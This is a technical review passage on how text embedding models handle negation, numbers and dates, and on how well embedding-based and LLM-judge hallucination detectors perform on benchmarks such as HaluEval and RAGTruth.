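In *ALEE*, Michail, Psychias and colleagues (2026) extended this approach to translations. Their test compares a text in another language with its English original and with an edited version of the original. For example, the Romansh sentence "Il miedi crei che la terapia funcziuna" should be closer to "The doctor believes the treatment works" than to "The doctor doesn't believe the treatment works".

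They tested 17 embedding models on three collections of translated texts, which cover 200, 61 and 275 languages. Besides negation, the edits were:

- a role swap, which exchanges who acts and who is acted on;
- an antonym, such as "bad" for "good";
- a hypernym, a more general word such as "bird" for "penguin".

The table gives the triplet accuracy for each edit, averaged over the 17 models. Guessing would give 0.50.

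| Edit | 200 languages | 61 languages | 275 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Role swap | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Antonym | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Hypernym | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.71 |

Negation was the easiest edit on average in all three collections, although its lead in the 61-language set was only about one percentage point. LaBSE, an encoder trained to match translations, was an exception in the 275-language set, where it scored lower on negation (0.81) than on any other edit, including hypernyms (0.85).

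In the earlier test by Li and colleagues, role swaps were also harder than negation when confusions are compared with each type's share of the triplets. Role swaps made up about 16% of the triplets and 21% of the confusions, while negation made up about 37% of the triplets and 29% of the confusions. Li and colleagues conclude from the 29% figure that encoders handle negation poorly, but negation caused fewer confusions than its share of the triplets would predict.

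Larger models were not always better. Qwen3-Embedding-8B averaged 0.80 over the three collections, while the much smaller LaBSE averaged 0.88. Size did help within the Qwen family, where the version with 0.6 billion parameters averaged 0.69.

Accuracy also fell by about 15% from single sentences to paragraphs, even though the edit changed only one sentence. That is a reason to compare an answer sentence by sentence with its source, as Sudjianto and colleagues' groundedness score does, instead of embedding the whole answer.

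These accuracies probably understate how well the models would do in English. They cover many languages that were rare in the training data, and accuracy correlated strongly with the amount of training text in a language (rank correlation of about 0.75). The test also doesn't show whether the models rely on shared wording rather than meaning, because in most of these languages the translation shares few words with either English sentence.

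In another respect the test may be too easy. The program rewrites the whole sentence to make an edit and can lose other content. In the 200-language set, the originals had a median length of 24 tokens and the edited versions 20. An encoder might favor the original because it is more complete. Comparing the edited sentence with an unedited one that had gone through the same program would rule this out.

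### Inserting "not" or a harmless word

A sentence and its negation share nearly all their words, so a high cosine similarity between them may reflect the shared wording rather than a particular weakness with negation. Keuren, Ponsen and Bagheri (2026), in *Finding Meaning in Embeddings*, address this by comparing insertions of equal size. They insert either "not" or an article ("a" or "the") at random places in a sentence, using the equivalent words in Dutch, and compute the cosine similarity between each new version and the original.

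An encoder that registers negation should give the versions with "not" lower cosines. Keuren and colleagues plot the distribution of cosines for each kind of insertion, which gives two Concept Separation Curves. They scale both curves to a total of 1 and measure their overlap:

$$\text{overlap} = \sum_i \min(f_i, g_i)$$

Here $f_i$ and $g_i$ are the heights of the two curves at cosine value $i$. An overlap of 0 means the curves are fully separate, and 1 means they are identical.

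| Method | Short Dutch skill descriptions | Short English web sentences | All English web sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| GroNLP (Dutch BERT) | 0.02 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| LaBSE | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| TF-IDF (weighted word counts) | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| MPNet | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

GroNLP separated the two insertions almost perfectly in short Dutch texts but not in English, which it was hardly trained on. LaBSE did best in English. The overlap was usually higher for longer sentences, where a single word changes a smaller share of the text.

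TF-IDF's results show why a low overlap is weak evidence that a model understands negation. TF-IDF only counts words and gives rare ones more weight, yet it separated the Dutch insertions better than several neural models. This may be only because the Dutch word for "not" was rarer in these texts than the articles.

The overlap also does not show which curve is closer to the original. For FastText, an older method based on word vectors, the negated versions of the Dutch skill descriptions were closer to the originals than the versions with an added article, when they should have been farther away.

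The MPNet result looks doubtful. Some of its cosines were near −1, which would mean that adding one small word nearly reversed the vector's direction. Keuren and colleagues attribute this to sensitivity to word position, but a set-up error seems at least as likely, since an MPNet encoder was among the better models in Li and colleagues' test.

### The older claim that encoders ignore negation

Much of the early evidence came from BERT, which learns by filling in missing words. *What BERT is not* (Ettinger, 2019) compared the probabilities BERT gave to true and false completions. The true completion was always more probable for affirmative sentences like "A robin is a ___", but never for negated ones like "A robin is not a ___".

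Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, found a similar pattern in a much larger test with five models. BERT's most probable completion was "fly" for both "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___". In most cases, adding a negation left the ranking of possible words much the same, with rank correlations above 0.85.

Even then, BERT did not completely ignore negation. The larger BERT model's top word stayed the same when the sentence was negated in at most 54% of cases, depending on the dataset. Ettinger also tried a few sentences that sounded more natural. The same model gave the true completion a higher probability than the false one in all of the negated sentences, such as "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very ___", but in only 75% of the affirmative ones. Ettinger suspects that natural statements like these are more common in the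 training data.

Kassner and Schütze showed that BERT can learn negation if its training requires it. They built an artificial set of true and false sentences, in which the false ones differed only by an added or missing "not". After training on labelled examples, BERT classified all the new sentences correctly.

These experiments tested word prediction, and a model can predict the wrong word even if its sentence vector encodes the negation. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that open-weight LLMs can also answer wrongly even though some of their components process negation correctly. Attention in the late layers tends to rely on simple shortcuts, which often makes the answer wrong, and switching off the responsible parts greatly improved accuracy. Many current encoders started as LLMs of this kind, but it is unclear whether these shortcuts remain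 after contrastive training.

Tests of sentence vectors suggest that negation changes the vector, but often only slightly. *The Sound of Absence* (2026) tested two models that match descriptions with sound recordings. In both, a negated description was at least as close to its affirmative version as to a paraphrase of itself. In the larger model, WAVE-7B, adding or removing a negation had only 12% of the effect of replacing the sound. Two descriptions that mentioned the same sounds but negated different ones still had a similarity of 0.90.

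Alshehri and colleagues measured a stronger negation signal in CLIP for "not a dog" (0.65) than for "without a dog" (0.59) or "no dog" (0.53). A test that only inserts "not" may therefore overestimate how well an encoder handles other forms of negation.

The ALEE results are the best evidence that encoders no longer ignore negation entirely. An encoder that did would score about 0.50 on ALEE, and the tested encoders averaged 0.77 to 0.84. But they still chose the negated sentence in roughly one case in five. Developers have also fine-tuned encoders specifically on negation, and *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) compares several of them.

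### Rewordings that stay close

Other tests give a more favourable picture of encoders. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) used EmbeddingGemma, a small Google encoder, to compare Standard American English with other varieties of English. Rule-based rewrites into five dialects, including African American and Singaporean English, had average similarities above 0.98 with the original. Versions with typing errors and translations scored between 0.66 and 0.98.

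In a separate set, people rewrote tweets from African American English into Standard American English. These pairs averaged 0.92, compared with 0.41 for unrelated texts.

Yang concludes that the encoder captures the equivalent meaning of the dialect versions. But shared wording could produce the same result, because rule-based rewrites presumably keep most of the words. Translations also keep the meaning but scored lower. In the tweet set, swapping a few letters gave a higher similarity (0.96) than a human rewrite did.

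Yang's test also has no distractors, so it doesn't measure whether the encoder can detect a change of meaning. In ALEE's 200-language set, the same encoder chose the wrong English sentence in nearly a quarter of the role-swap triplets.

*Using Semantic Uncertainty to Estimate Transition Relevance in Turn-taking* (2026) tests its encoder on triplets, each containing a possible continuation of a conversation, a paraphrase of it in clearly different words, and an unrelated distractor of similar length. The original was closer to its paraphrase than to the distractor in 77 of 78 triplets, which is good evidence that the encoder does more than count shared words.

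The distractors in that test were on other topics, though, so an encoder could reject them by topic alone. An encoder can pass it and still fail on the motorcycle captions, which all share a topic. That harder test is the relevant one for a program that checks details against a source, but the easier test may be the relevant one for a program that groups very different answers.

### From sensitivity to error rates

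Minimal pairs show which changes an encoder tends to miss, but not how often a deployed checker will miss them, because that also depends on how often LLMs make each kind of error, which these tests do not measure. For example, suppose an encoder misses 20% of role swaps. Those misses would account for 0.4% of an LLM's false answers if role swaps make up 2% of them, and 6% if role swaps make up 30%. The tests here also leave out other common errors, such as wrong numbers.

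Some of the test sentences are unlike anything an LLM would write. One role swap in ALEE produced a sentence containing "the effects that the tide looks at". Michail and colleagues reasonably count it as a valid test, since its meaning has changed, but an encoder's score on it is little evidence of how well the encoder detects plausible errors. Li and colleagues kept only the distractors that an NLI model rated as contradictions with more than 90% confidence. This filter excludes subtler errors, which may be harder to detect.

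Triplet tests also don't account for the cutoff that a deployed checker uses. Suppose a paraphrase scores 0.95 and a distractor 0.94. The encoder passes the triplet test, but a similarity gate with a cutoff of 0.80 accepts both texts. If the scores are 0.70 and 0.75, the encoder fails the triplet test, but the gate blocks the false distractor along with the correct paraphrase. Measuring how often a checker accepts false answers or rejects correct ones requires answers written by LLMs, with reliable labels of which ones are wrong.

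## Sentence-pair tests with changed numbers

The tests so far leave out wrong numbers, where changing one digit can make a claim false. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) contrasts "blood pressure is 120/80 mmHg", a normal reading, with "blood pressure is 180/110 mmHg", a dangerous one. Unlike names, numbers also have an order, and the same quantity can be written quite differently, as with "2 kilometres" and "2000 metres".

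### How tokenisers split numbers

Most tokenisers are designed to compress text, so they give common words their own token but often split numbers into pieces. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) describes two common rules for splitting numbers. Qwen models and early Llama models make each digit a separate token. Newer Llama models and OpenAI's open models have a token for every number of up to three digits and split longer ones. Under the second rule, a tokeniser that splits from the left turns "2000" into "200" and "0", and "20000" into "200" and "00". The two numbers then share their first token, although one is ten times the other.

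Some tokenisers split numbers of the same length in different places. For example, one five-digit number may be split after the first digit and another after the second. *TokEval* (2026), a set of tests for tokenisers, measures how often this happens.

A number is also a small part of its sentence. *NumColBERT* (Fujimaki and Kato, 2026) describes this problem in ColBERT, a search model that keeps a separate vector for each token and adds up the best matches. A number has only one or two tokens, so good matches on the other words can easily outweigh it. Their version gives number tokens a learned extra weight. Removing that weight lowered its score on a financial search test from 0.592 to 0.545, where 1 is a perfect ranking.

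### Questions with a numerical threshold

Deng and colleagues built a test of 1,000 questions, each with two candidate answers that differ only in a number. One item asks which stocks have a price-to-earnings (P/E) ratio above 200:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Question | Which stocks have a P/E ratio above 200? |
| Correct answer | Stock ABC has a P/E of 220. |
| Wrong answer | Stock ABC has a P/E of 180. |

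Deng and colleagues took the questions from a collection of real queries to financial databases, keeping those with a single number and a "greater than" or "less than" condition. An LLM then wrote the candidate answers and a reversed version of each question, such as "below 200" for "above 200". An encoder passes an item if the question's vector has a higher cosine similarity with the correct answer's vector than with the wrong one's.

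The 13 encoders averaged 0.54 over all number formats, compared with 0.50 for guessing. The six open encoders built from LLMs averaged about 0.56, and the five BERT-like ones averaged 0.51. On the original version, with whole numbers from 1 to 999, no encoder exceeded 0.54.

The format of the numbers made a large difference for the LLM-based encoders but not for the others. This table gives the average accuracy in percent:

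| Example of format | BERT-like encoders | LLM-based encoders | All 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 52 | 68 | 62 |
| 0.008 | 52 | 60 | 56 |
| 8 | 52 | 60 | 56 |
| 800 | 52 | 52 | 52 |
| 8000 | 51 | 51 | 51 |
| 3035 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Deng and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to the number of significant figures. But 8, 800 and 8000 all have one significant figure, and accuracy still fell as the number of zeros increased, so the length of the written number seems to matter too.

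Splitting numbers into tokens is a plausible cause, since longer numbers have more pieces, but it can't be the only one. Most of the encoders did only slightly better on numbers spelled out as words, such as "twenty-four". Qwen3-Embedding-8B, whose tokenizer makes each digit a separate token, scored only 52% on four-digit numbers.

The surrounding words also contributed to the errors. Most encoders did better when Deng and colleagues reduced the items to questions like "Which number is above 200?" with only "220" and "180" as answers. This fits the concern that a sentence's topic obscures its number.

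An encoder can score near 50% and still distinguish 220 from 180. Both numbers are 20 away from 200, so even an encoder whose cosines followed numerical distance perfectly would rate them equally close. To pass, an encoder must produce a question vector that the word "above" shifts towards larger numbers.

The encoders did much better on "above" questions than on "below" questions. An encoder that always picked the larger number would get all the "above" questions right and all the "below" questions wrong, scoring 50% overall. A bias toward larger numbers could explain part of the result.

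The threshold test is most relevant to search, where a user may ask for companies above a certain size. It is easier to compare an answer with a reference, or to compare repeated answers to an arithmetic question with each other, because neither task involves a threshold.

### Similar digits or similar amounts

Opitz and Michail (2026), in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, tested more directly whether cosine similarity follows numerical distance. They gave 24 encoders short phrases with lengths, masses, volumes and times. For each phrase, they ranked the others by cosine similarity and by true distance, then compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau. Tau is 1 if the rankings order every pair the same way, −1 if they order every pair in opposite ways, and 0 if agreements and disagreements balance.

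The average tau was 0.36, which corresponds to ordering about 68% of pairs correctly. The best encoder reached 0.50, or about 75% of pairs. This is well above chance, but the encoders still made some odd errors. For instance, both all-mpnet-base-v2 and Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B rated 2.5 metres as more similar to 7.5 metres than to 3 metres.

To find out what the encoders followed instead, Opitz and Michail took 50 random whole numbers and 50 random decimals between −1,000 and 1,000. They compared the cosine similarity of every pair with three distances:

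- character edit distance, the smallest number of characters to insert, delete or replace to turn one number into the other;
- token edit distance, the same count for the encoder's own tokens;
- numerical distance, the difference between the two values.

The table gives Kendall's tau for five of the encoders. A higher value means cosine similarity agreed more strongly with closeness on that measure.

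| Encoder | Characters | Tokens | Numerical value |
|---|---|---|---|
| EmbeddingGemma | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.12 |
| LaBSE | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.28 |

For 19 of the 24 encoders, cosine similarity agreed better with the numbers' textual form than with their value. The other five agreed best with the value, though for two of them the tau with value was below 0.1.

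Mixing whole numbers with long decimals could distort this comparison, because the two types always look different. But the result is even clearer for pairs of whole numbers, where character distance beat numerical distance for all 24 encoders.

The results also suggest that shared characters matter more than shared tokens. Seven encoders split numbers into single digits, so their character and token distances are the same. Among the other 17, character distance beat numerical distance for 12, but token distance did so for only five. Giving every digit its own token doesn't solve the problem, since EmbeddingGemma and the Qwen encoders do this and were among those that followed the text most closely.

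### A worked example with a dose

Suppose the reference answer is "500 mg". The table compares it with five answers an LLM might give.

| Answer | Character edits from "500 mg" | Difference in dose |
|---|---|---|
| 5000 mg | 1 | 4,500 mg |
| 50 mg | 1 | 450 mg |
| 400 mg | 1 | 100 mg |
| 475 mg | 3 | 25 mg |
| 0.5 g | 4 | none |

Ranking the answers by digits puts a tenfold overdose among the three closest and the only correct answer, "0.5 g", last. Ranking them by magnitude puts the correct answer first and 475 mg second. A similarity gate that followed digits could therefore pass the overdose and block the correct answer. Real encoders follow digits only loosely, so this example shows which errors are a risk but doesn't measure how often they occur. Opitz and Michail found, however, that all-mpnet-base-v2 and Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B were unreliable at matching equal amounts in different units.

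A checker must determine whether two amounts are equal, but these tests mostly measure whether they are close. Even if similarity scores tracked magnitude perfectly, 475 mg would score almost as high as the correct dose. The years 1912 and 1913 differ by only one digit and one year, so neither similarity of digits nor similarity of value would separate them by much.

Search systems also have trouble with dates. Hassani, Romero and colleagues (2026), in *TEMPS*, give the example of a question about who led the World Health Organization between 2006 and 2017. A passage about someone who led it in other years is just as close in topic. They added a separate time score to several encoders, which improved every encoder's ranking of results on three benchmarks. Cosine similarity alone had evidently missed some information about dates.

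### Whether the vector contains the number

As with negation, the vector may contain information that cosine similarity does not use. In *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?*, Wallace, Wang and colleagues (2019) gave early evidence of this. They trained small neural networks to read a number's value from its vector, using 80% of the whole numbers in a range for training and the rest for testing.

For numbers from 0 to 999, networks that estimated a number's value from its vector had a typical error of about 14 with GloVe, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector. The error was 29 with BERT and 293 with random vectors. GloVe had learned its vectors only from the words that appear near each number in ordinary text. For numbers up to 9,999, the typical error rose to 174 for GloVe and 432 for BERT, and the networks failed on numbers outside the range they had trained on.

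More recent LLMs store numbers much more precisely. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (*Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, 2025) recovered the exact value of nearly every number from 0 to 999 in most of the models they tested. Their method assumes that the entries of a number's vector rise and fall in waves as the number grows. Simpler linear methods recovered much less. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, 2025) extended the result to numbers in ordinary sentences, usually with over 90% accuracy. When a number was split into several tokens, they could also recover the next-to-last token from the last token's vector 99% of the time, but accuracy fell quickly for numbers longer than three tokens.

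Waves can store a number exactly and still make cosine similarity misleading. Suppose a vector represents a number by its position on three circles, which repeat every 10, 100 and 1,000. Every number from 0 to 999 then has its own vector, and the cosine between two numbers that differ by $d$ is

$$\frac{1}{3}\left[\cos\frac{2\pi d}{10} + \cos\frac{2\pi d}{100} + \cos\frac{2\pi d}{1000}\right]$$

For 500 and 400, $d$ is 100 and the cosine is 0.94. For 500 and 475, $d$ is 25 and the cosine is about 0. Although 400 is further from 500 than 475 is, it scores far higher because it shares its last two digits with 500. Real vectors are more complicated, and whether such circles form depends on training. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) found a clear circle for the last digit in a model trained to add nine-digit numbers, but no such circle in a model trained on three-digit numbers.

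These results come from the vectors of single tokens, mostly in LLMs without contrastive training. It is less clear how much numerical information remains in an encoder's sentence vector. Opitz and Michail trained a linear model to predict numerical closeness from the differences between two vectors' entries. It raised the average tau only from 0.33 to 0.36 on new pairs, so they reject the idea that cosine similarity merely weights the entries wrongly. That seems right for simple reweighting, but Kadlčík and colleagues showed that linear methods can miss numbers stored as waves, so the sentence vectors may contain more numerical information than this test could find.

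Deng and colleagues also tried to predict the number in an answer from its sentence vector. They concluded that BERT-like encoders store numbers in a more accessible form than LLM-based ones, but their evidence does not support this. They scored the predictions with adjusted R², which measures how much of the variation a prediction explains and corrects for the number of inputs. It should never exceed 1, but all 13 of their scores do, and one is 4.98. This happens because the correction changes sign when the vectors have more entries than there are test items. For vectors of the same length, a higher score then means a worse prediction.

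A radiology study gives better evidence that cosine similarity between sentence vectors can reflect size. In *QureRadEmbed*, Prabhu, Sahil and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3-Embedding-4B scored 0.521, barely above chance, on triplets that tested the size of a finding. They then trained it on reports and on examples that changed one attribute at a time, such as size, count or side of the body. Its average accuracy over ten such attributes reached 0.996, though on artificial examples much like those in its training. The near-chance score therefore reflects the encoder's training more than a fixed limit of comparing single vectors.

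## Benchmark tests of detectors that compare an answer with its source

Unlike sentence-pair tests, benchmarks of hallucination detectors contain whole, labeled answers, so they can measure what share of the false answers a detector catches. In *The Semantic Illusion* (December 2025), Sinha used four datasets to test detectors that compare an answer with its source. On one dataset, the detectors could catch about 95% of the hallucinations only by flagging every good answer too. Sinha concluded that developers should stop using cosine similarity for safety.

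The result is less dramatic than it sounds, because a detector that scored answers at random would also have to flag about 95% of the good answers to reach that coverage.

### Setting the threshold by conformal calibration

The simplest of these detectors scores an answer as one minus its highest cosine similarity with any retrieved document:

$$s(r) = 1 - \max_{j} \cos(r, d_j)$$

Here $r$ is the answer's vector and the $d_j$ are the documents' vectors. An answer with cosines of 0.62, 0.91 and 0.74 to three documents gets a score of 0.09. Answers with higher scores are more suspicious, but a developer cannot tell from 0.09 alone how likely this answer is to be false.

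Sinha therefore used conformal calibration, which sets the threshold from known hallucinations so that the detector catches a chosen share of new ones. It works as follows:

1. Choose the share $\alpha$ of hallucinations that the detector may miss, such as 5%.
2. Collect $n$ known hallucinations and compute their scores.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score in position $\alpha(n+1)$, rounded down.
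4. Flag every new answer that scores at or above the threshold.

If a developer has 19 known hallucinations and accepts missing 10%, the threshold is their second-lowest score, because 0.1 × 20 = 2. If a new hallucination is of the same kind as the old ones, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 20 possible places among their scores. The detector misses it only in the two lowest places, so it catches it with a probability of at least 90%. Sinha used about 600 hallucinations and a target of 95%, which puts the threshold at roughly the 30th-lowest score.

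The guarantee fails if new hallucinations differ from the old ones. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) used a related method to select passages that support or refute a claim. The method's coverage stayed close to the target on VitaminC but fell up to 12.7 percentage points short when the data shifted to FEVER.

The guarantee of reaching the target coverage also holds however poor the score is. *Inference-Time Conformal Reasoning with Valid Factuality Control for Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about a similar method, which calibrates on false items to keep false statements out of an LLM's reasoning. However, a poor score makes the detector flag more good answers.

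If a detector scored answers at random, a threshold that flagged about 95% of the hallucinations would also flag about 95% of the good answers. At any coverage, a random detector's false positive rate equals the coverage, so this is the baseline for judging Sinha's results.

### Where the false answers came from

The four datasets contain very different kinds of error. For Natural Questions, a collection of questions with known answers, Sinha created the hallucinations by replacing each answer with a plausible but wrong one from a different document.

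To build *HaluEval*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT a question, its right answer and some relevant text, and asked for a false answer that sounded plausible. They used two styles of prompt, then had ChatGPT pick the more plausible of the two false answers. One question asks for a politician's party, and the false answer is "Labour Party" instead of "Conservative".

HaluEval has 10,000 examples each for question answering, dialogue and summaries. The right answers came from existing datasets. It also has a separate set of 5,000 ordinary ChatGPT responses, and human labellers found hallucinations in 19.5% of them.

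*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) collected errors that LLMs made without being asked for false content. Six models used retrieved passages to answer everyday questions, summarised news articles and described businesses from structured data. Two annotators independently marked the unsupported parts of each of the 17,790 responses, and 43.1% had at least one such part.

In one example, the source recommends an ultrasound between 24 and 30 weeks for the best pictures, but the LLM's answer gives 20 to 32 weeks. The annotators also marked information that was true but missing from the source, so the labels measure faithfulness to the source rather than truth.

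The WikiBio dataset comes from *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023). A version of GPT-3 wrote its 238 Wikipedia-style passages without being given a source. Annotators rated 40% of the 1,908 sentences as seriously inaccurate, 33% as slightly inaccurate and 27% as accurate. GPT-3 had invented the entire content of many passages.

### False positive rates near 95% coverage

The table compares Sinha's results with those of a random detector.

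| Dataset | Origin of the false answers | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Answers swapped between documents | 0% |
| WikiBio | GPT-3 writing from memory | 50% |
| RAGTruth | Six LLMs working from a source | 88% |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT asked to write false answers | 100% |
| Any dataset, random scores | – | 95% |

These rates come from a detector that averaged, with equal weights, the embedding score, a score from an NLI model and a measure of how many of the answer's words were missing from the source. Sinha reports the embedding score separately for two of the datasets, and its false positive rates were also 0% on Natural Questions and 100% on HaluEval. Larger encoders did not solve the problem on HaluEval. The WikiBio and RAGTruth rows are only indirect evidence about embeddings.

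Two of the rates are also imprecise. The RAGTruth test had only 65 faithful answers. The detector flagged 57 of them (88%), and a random detector would have flagged about 62 (95%). The 95% confidence interval for the detector's rate runs from 77% to 94.5%, so it was probably better than chance, but perhaps only slightly.

Even less evidence supports the WikiBio result. Sinha gives the dataset's hallucination rate as 92%, which would leave about 19 faithful passages out of 238. Even if the test used all 19, the true false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 70%.

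Sinha also describes the WikiBio scores as reversed, with hallucinations closer to the source than faithful passages. But the study's average scores are higher for hallucinations, as the detector assumes. The false positive rate of 50%, well below the 95% expected from random scoring, also suggests that the scores are not reversed.

On HaluEval, the detector flagged every good answer but missed 5.5% of the hallucinations. The missed ones therefore scored as less suspicious than every good answer in the test, which is worse than failing to tell the two groups apart.

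### Whether the difference is between synthetic and real errors

ChatGPT wrote most of HaluEval's false answers because a prompt told it to. Niu and colleagues warn that such artificial hallucinations can differ substantially from natural ones, which in HaluEval could appear only in the 5,000 ordinary ChatGPT responses. Sinha nonetheless calls the HaluEval answers real and the swapped answers synthetic, and concludes that tests on synthetic errors make detectors look too good.

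In the question-answering part of the HaluEval benchmark, false answers averaged 66 characters and right ones only 14, so a detector could do well just by measuring length. *Chainpoll* (2023), which introduced an LLM-based detector, left HaluEval out of its tests for this reason. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that wrong answers also tend to be longer when LLMs answer ordinary questions, though length still doesn't measure truth.

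Answer length may have hurt the source comparison. A false answer in a full sentence can repeat several words from the source, while a right answer like "Conservative" repeats only one. The false answer might then be closer to the source, which could help explain why some hallucinations were scored as less suspicious than every good answer. Cosine similarity can also give the opposite result on HaluEval. Marín compared answers with the question instead of the source and measured an AUROC of 0.941 on the question-answering part.

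The distance between the false answers and the source explains the four results better than whether the false answers are synthetic or real. A swapped answer comes from another document and is often about something else. GPT-3's invented biographies can also stray far from the real ones. In RAGTruth, responses average 131 words, and those with hallucinations have on average only about two marked passages, so most of the text may still match the source. For HaluEval, ChatGPT was asked to select false answers close to the right ones.

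By this account, a synthetic test can be as hard as a natural one if its false answers stay close enough to the source. The minimal pairs in the earlier sections are an example. Sinha's practical advice still holds in a narrower form. Testing a detector on swapped answers shows little about how well it catches errors that stay on topic.

Faithful answers also vary in how closely they follow the source. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) measured this in financial question answering, using word overlap rather than embeddings. The median overlap with the source was 0.545 for faithful answers and 0.338 for hallucinations. But the faithful answers included both near-copies and loose paraphrases, while the hallucinations mostly fell in between. A single threshold would therefore wrongly flag many of the loose paraphrases as hallucinations.

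Another explanation Sinha offers is that training on human preferences makes LLMs' errors more convincing and so harder to detect. Such training rewards answers that people like, and people may well like confident, fluent ones. But the study does not compare models with and without this training on the same task, and its datasets also differ in their questions, sources and answer lengths. The GPT-3 version behind WikiBio is also a weak example of an older model without such training, because Li and colleagues' HaluEval paper lists it as one of OpenAI's InstructGPT models, which had already received it.

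### NLI models also failed at high coverage

On HaluEval, cosine similarity between embeddings, the NLI model and the word-overlap measure each had a false positive rate of 100% near 95% coverage. A weighted combination of all three, with weights learned from examples, did no better. The way embedding models represent texts therefore cannot be the only cause of the failure.

The NLI model's scores were still informative. The average entailment probability was 0.93 for faithful answers and 0.42 for hallucinations, and the AUROC was 0.81. But the model rated a minority of hallucinations as almost certainly supported, so catching 95% of all hallucinations required flagging every answer with an entailment probability below about 0.999, including virtually all the faithful ones.

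Sinha rightly concludes that a good AUROC does not guarantee good performance at high coverage. But the NLI model could still be useful to a developer who accepts lower coverage. Its scores for hallucinations were mostly near 0 or near 1. If the same was true of its scores for faithful answers, then based on the average scores, a threshold of 0.5 would catch roughly 58% of the hallucinations and flag roughly 7% of the faithful answers.

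A stronger combination of NLI models also did much better than the first one, with a false positive rate of 57% at 93% coverage. That rate is still too high for most uses, but a random detector's would be 93% at that coverage.

### The comparison with an LLM judge

Sinha then had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, judge 200 HaluEval answers. It wrongly flagged 7% of the good answers, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.4% to 13.7%. Sinha compares this with the 100% for embeddings and concludes that the task can be solved through reasoning.

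The two false-positive rates were measured with the detectors catching different shares of the hallucinations, and the judge caught only 67%. When the embedding detector caught the same share, it flagged about 78% of the good answers, so the judge is still far better. If 50 of 1,000 answers were hallucinations, both detectors would catch about 34 of them, but the judge would also flag about 67 good answers and the embedding detector about 741.

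However, it has not met Sinha's standard of 95% coverage. The prompt allowed only the answers "faithful" and "hallucination", so there was no score on which to set a lower threshold. Flagging some of the unflagged answers at random could raise coverage to 95%, but it would also raise the false positive rate to about 86%.

At lower coverage, the embedding detector does worse than chance. At 67% coverage it flagged 78% of the good answers, whereas a random detector would flag 67%. At 80% coverage it flagged 90%. Yet Sinha also reports an AUROC of 0.72 for the embedding score, well above chance. These numbers could all be correct only if about two-thirds of the hallucinations scored above nearly all the good answers and the rest scored below most of them.

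The judge's figures are also inconsistent. One table lists its 7% false positive rate in a column for 95% coverage and gives it an AUROC of 0.94. A yes-or-no judge with that false positive rate and 67% coverage would have an AUROC of only 0.80. Sinha posted two versions of the paper on consecutive days, which may explain some of the mismatches. The judge does much better than the embedding detector on either set of figures, but the share of hallucinations it catches is uncertain.

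The cost estimates also conflict. Sinha puts the judge at $15 per 1,000 answers and the combined detector at $0.10, and calls the difference a "safety tax". But an appendix gives the total cost of judging the 200 answers as about $0.02, or $0.10 per 1,000, the same as the combined detector. The difference in speed is clearer, since the judge took 1.8 seconds per answer and the combined detector took 12 milliseconds.

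Reasoning probably doesn't explain the difference either. The judge had to give its verdict directly, in at most ten tokens, so it could not work through the text in writing. It read the source and the answer together, as the NLI model did, and was probably larger and more capable. The NLI model's coverage, roughly estimated at 58% with 7% false positives, is not far below the judge's 67%.

Newer results on RAGTruth suggest that training matters as much as the type of model. *SIRIN* (Parchiev, Filimonov and colleagues, 2026) tested several models that read the source and the answer together. The table gives each model's AUROC on each task.

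| Model | Question answering | Summaries | Descriptions from data |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3-4B, no extra training | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, no extra training | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.93 |

Training on labelled examples moved Qwen3-4B, a small open LLM, from behind GPT-5.4-mini on every task to ahead of it on every task. DeBERTa, the same type of network as Sinha's NLI model, was no better than chance on the descriptions even after training. Reading both texts together is therefore not enough to make a good detector.

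These results show that most of the hallucinations in RAGTruth can be detected from the text, though LLM judges also make errors. The results cannot be compared directly with Sinha's 88%, because none of these models is an embedding model and Parchiev and colleagues do not report false positive rates at 95% coverage.

### Similarity to a reference answer

Other studies compared answers with a trusted reference instead of a retrieved source. This should be easier, because the reference contains the right facts and little else.

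The largest comparison comes from *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, in which Li and Shi (2026) asked 36 LLMs about 4,685 researchers, software tools and other subjects to measure how well the LLMs knew them. Their score, NameRank, is the share of LLMs that recognise a subject. An LLM judge counts a response as recognition only if it includes at least one specific, true fact that the question did not give away.

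Li and Shi also measured the cosine similarity between each response and a reference text of 100 to 200 words. The average was 0.88 for the 84,518 responses that showed recognition and 0.80 for the 43,831 that did not. These figures exclude responses in which the LLM declined to answer. They say the two groups overlap too much for any threshold to separate them. An encoder would give high scores to confident, invented biographies of real researchers.

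Such high scores were likely because each question gave the person's role and field. An LLM with no information about a particular computer scientist could still invent a biography about the right research area, and that biography would share a topic and much of its vocabulary with the reference.

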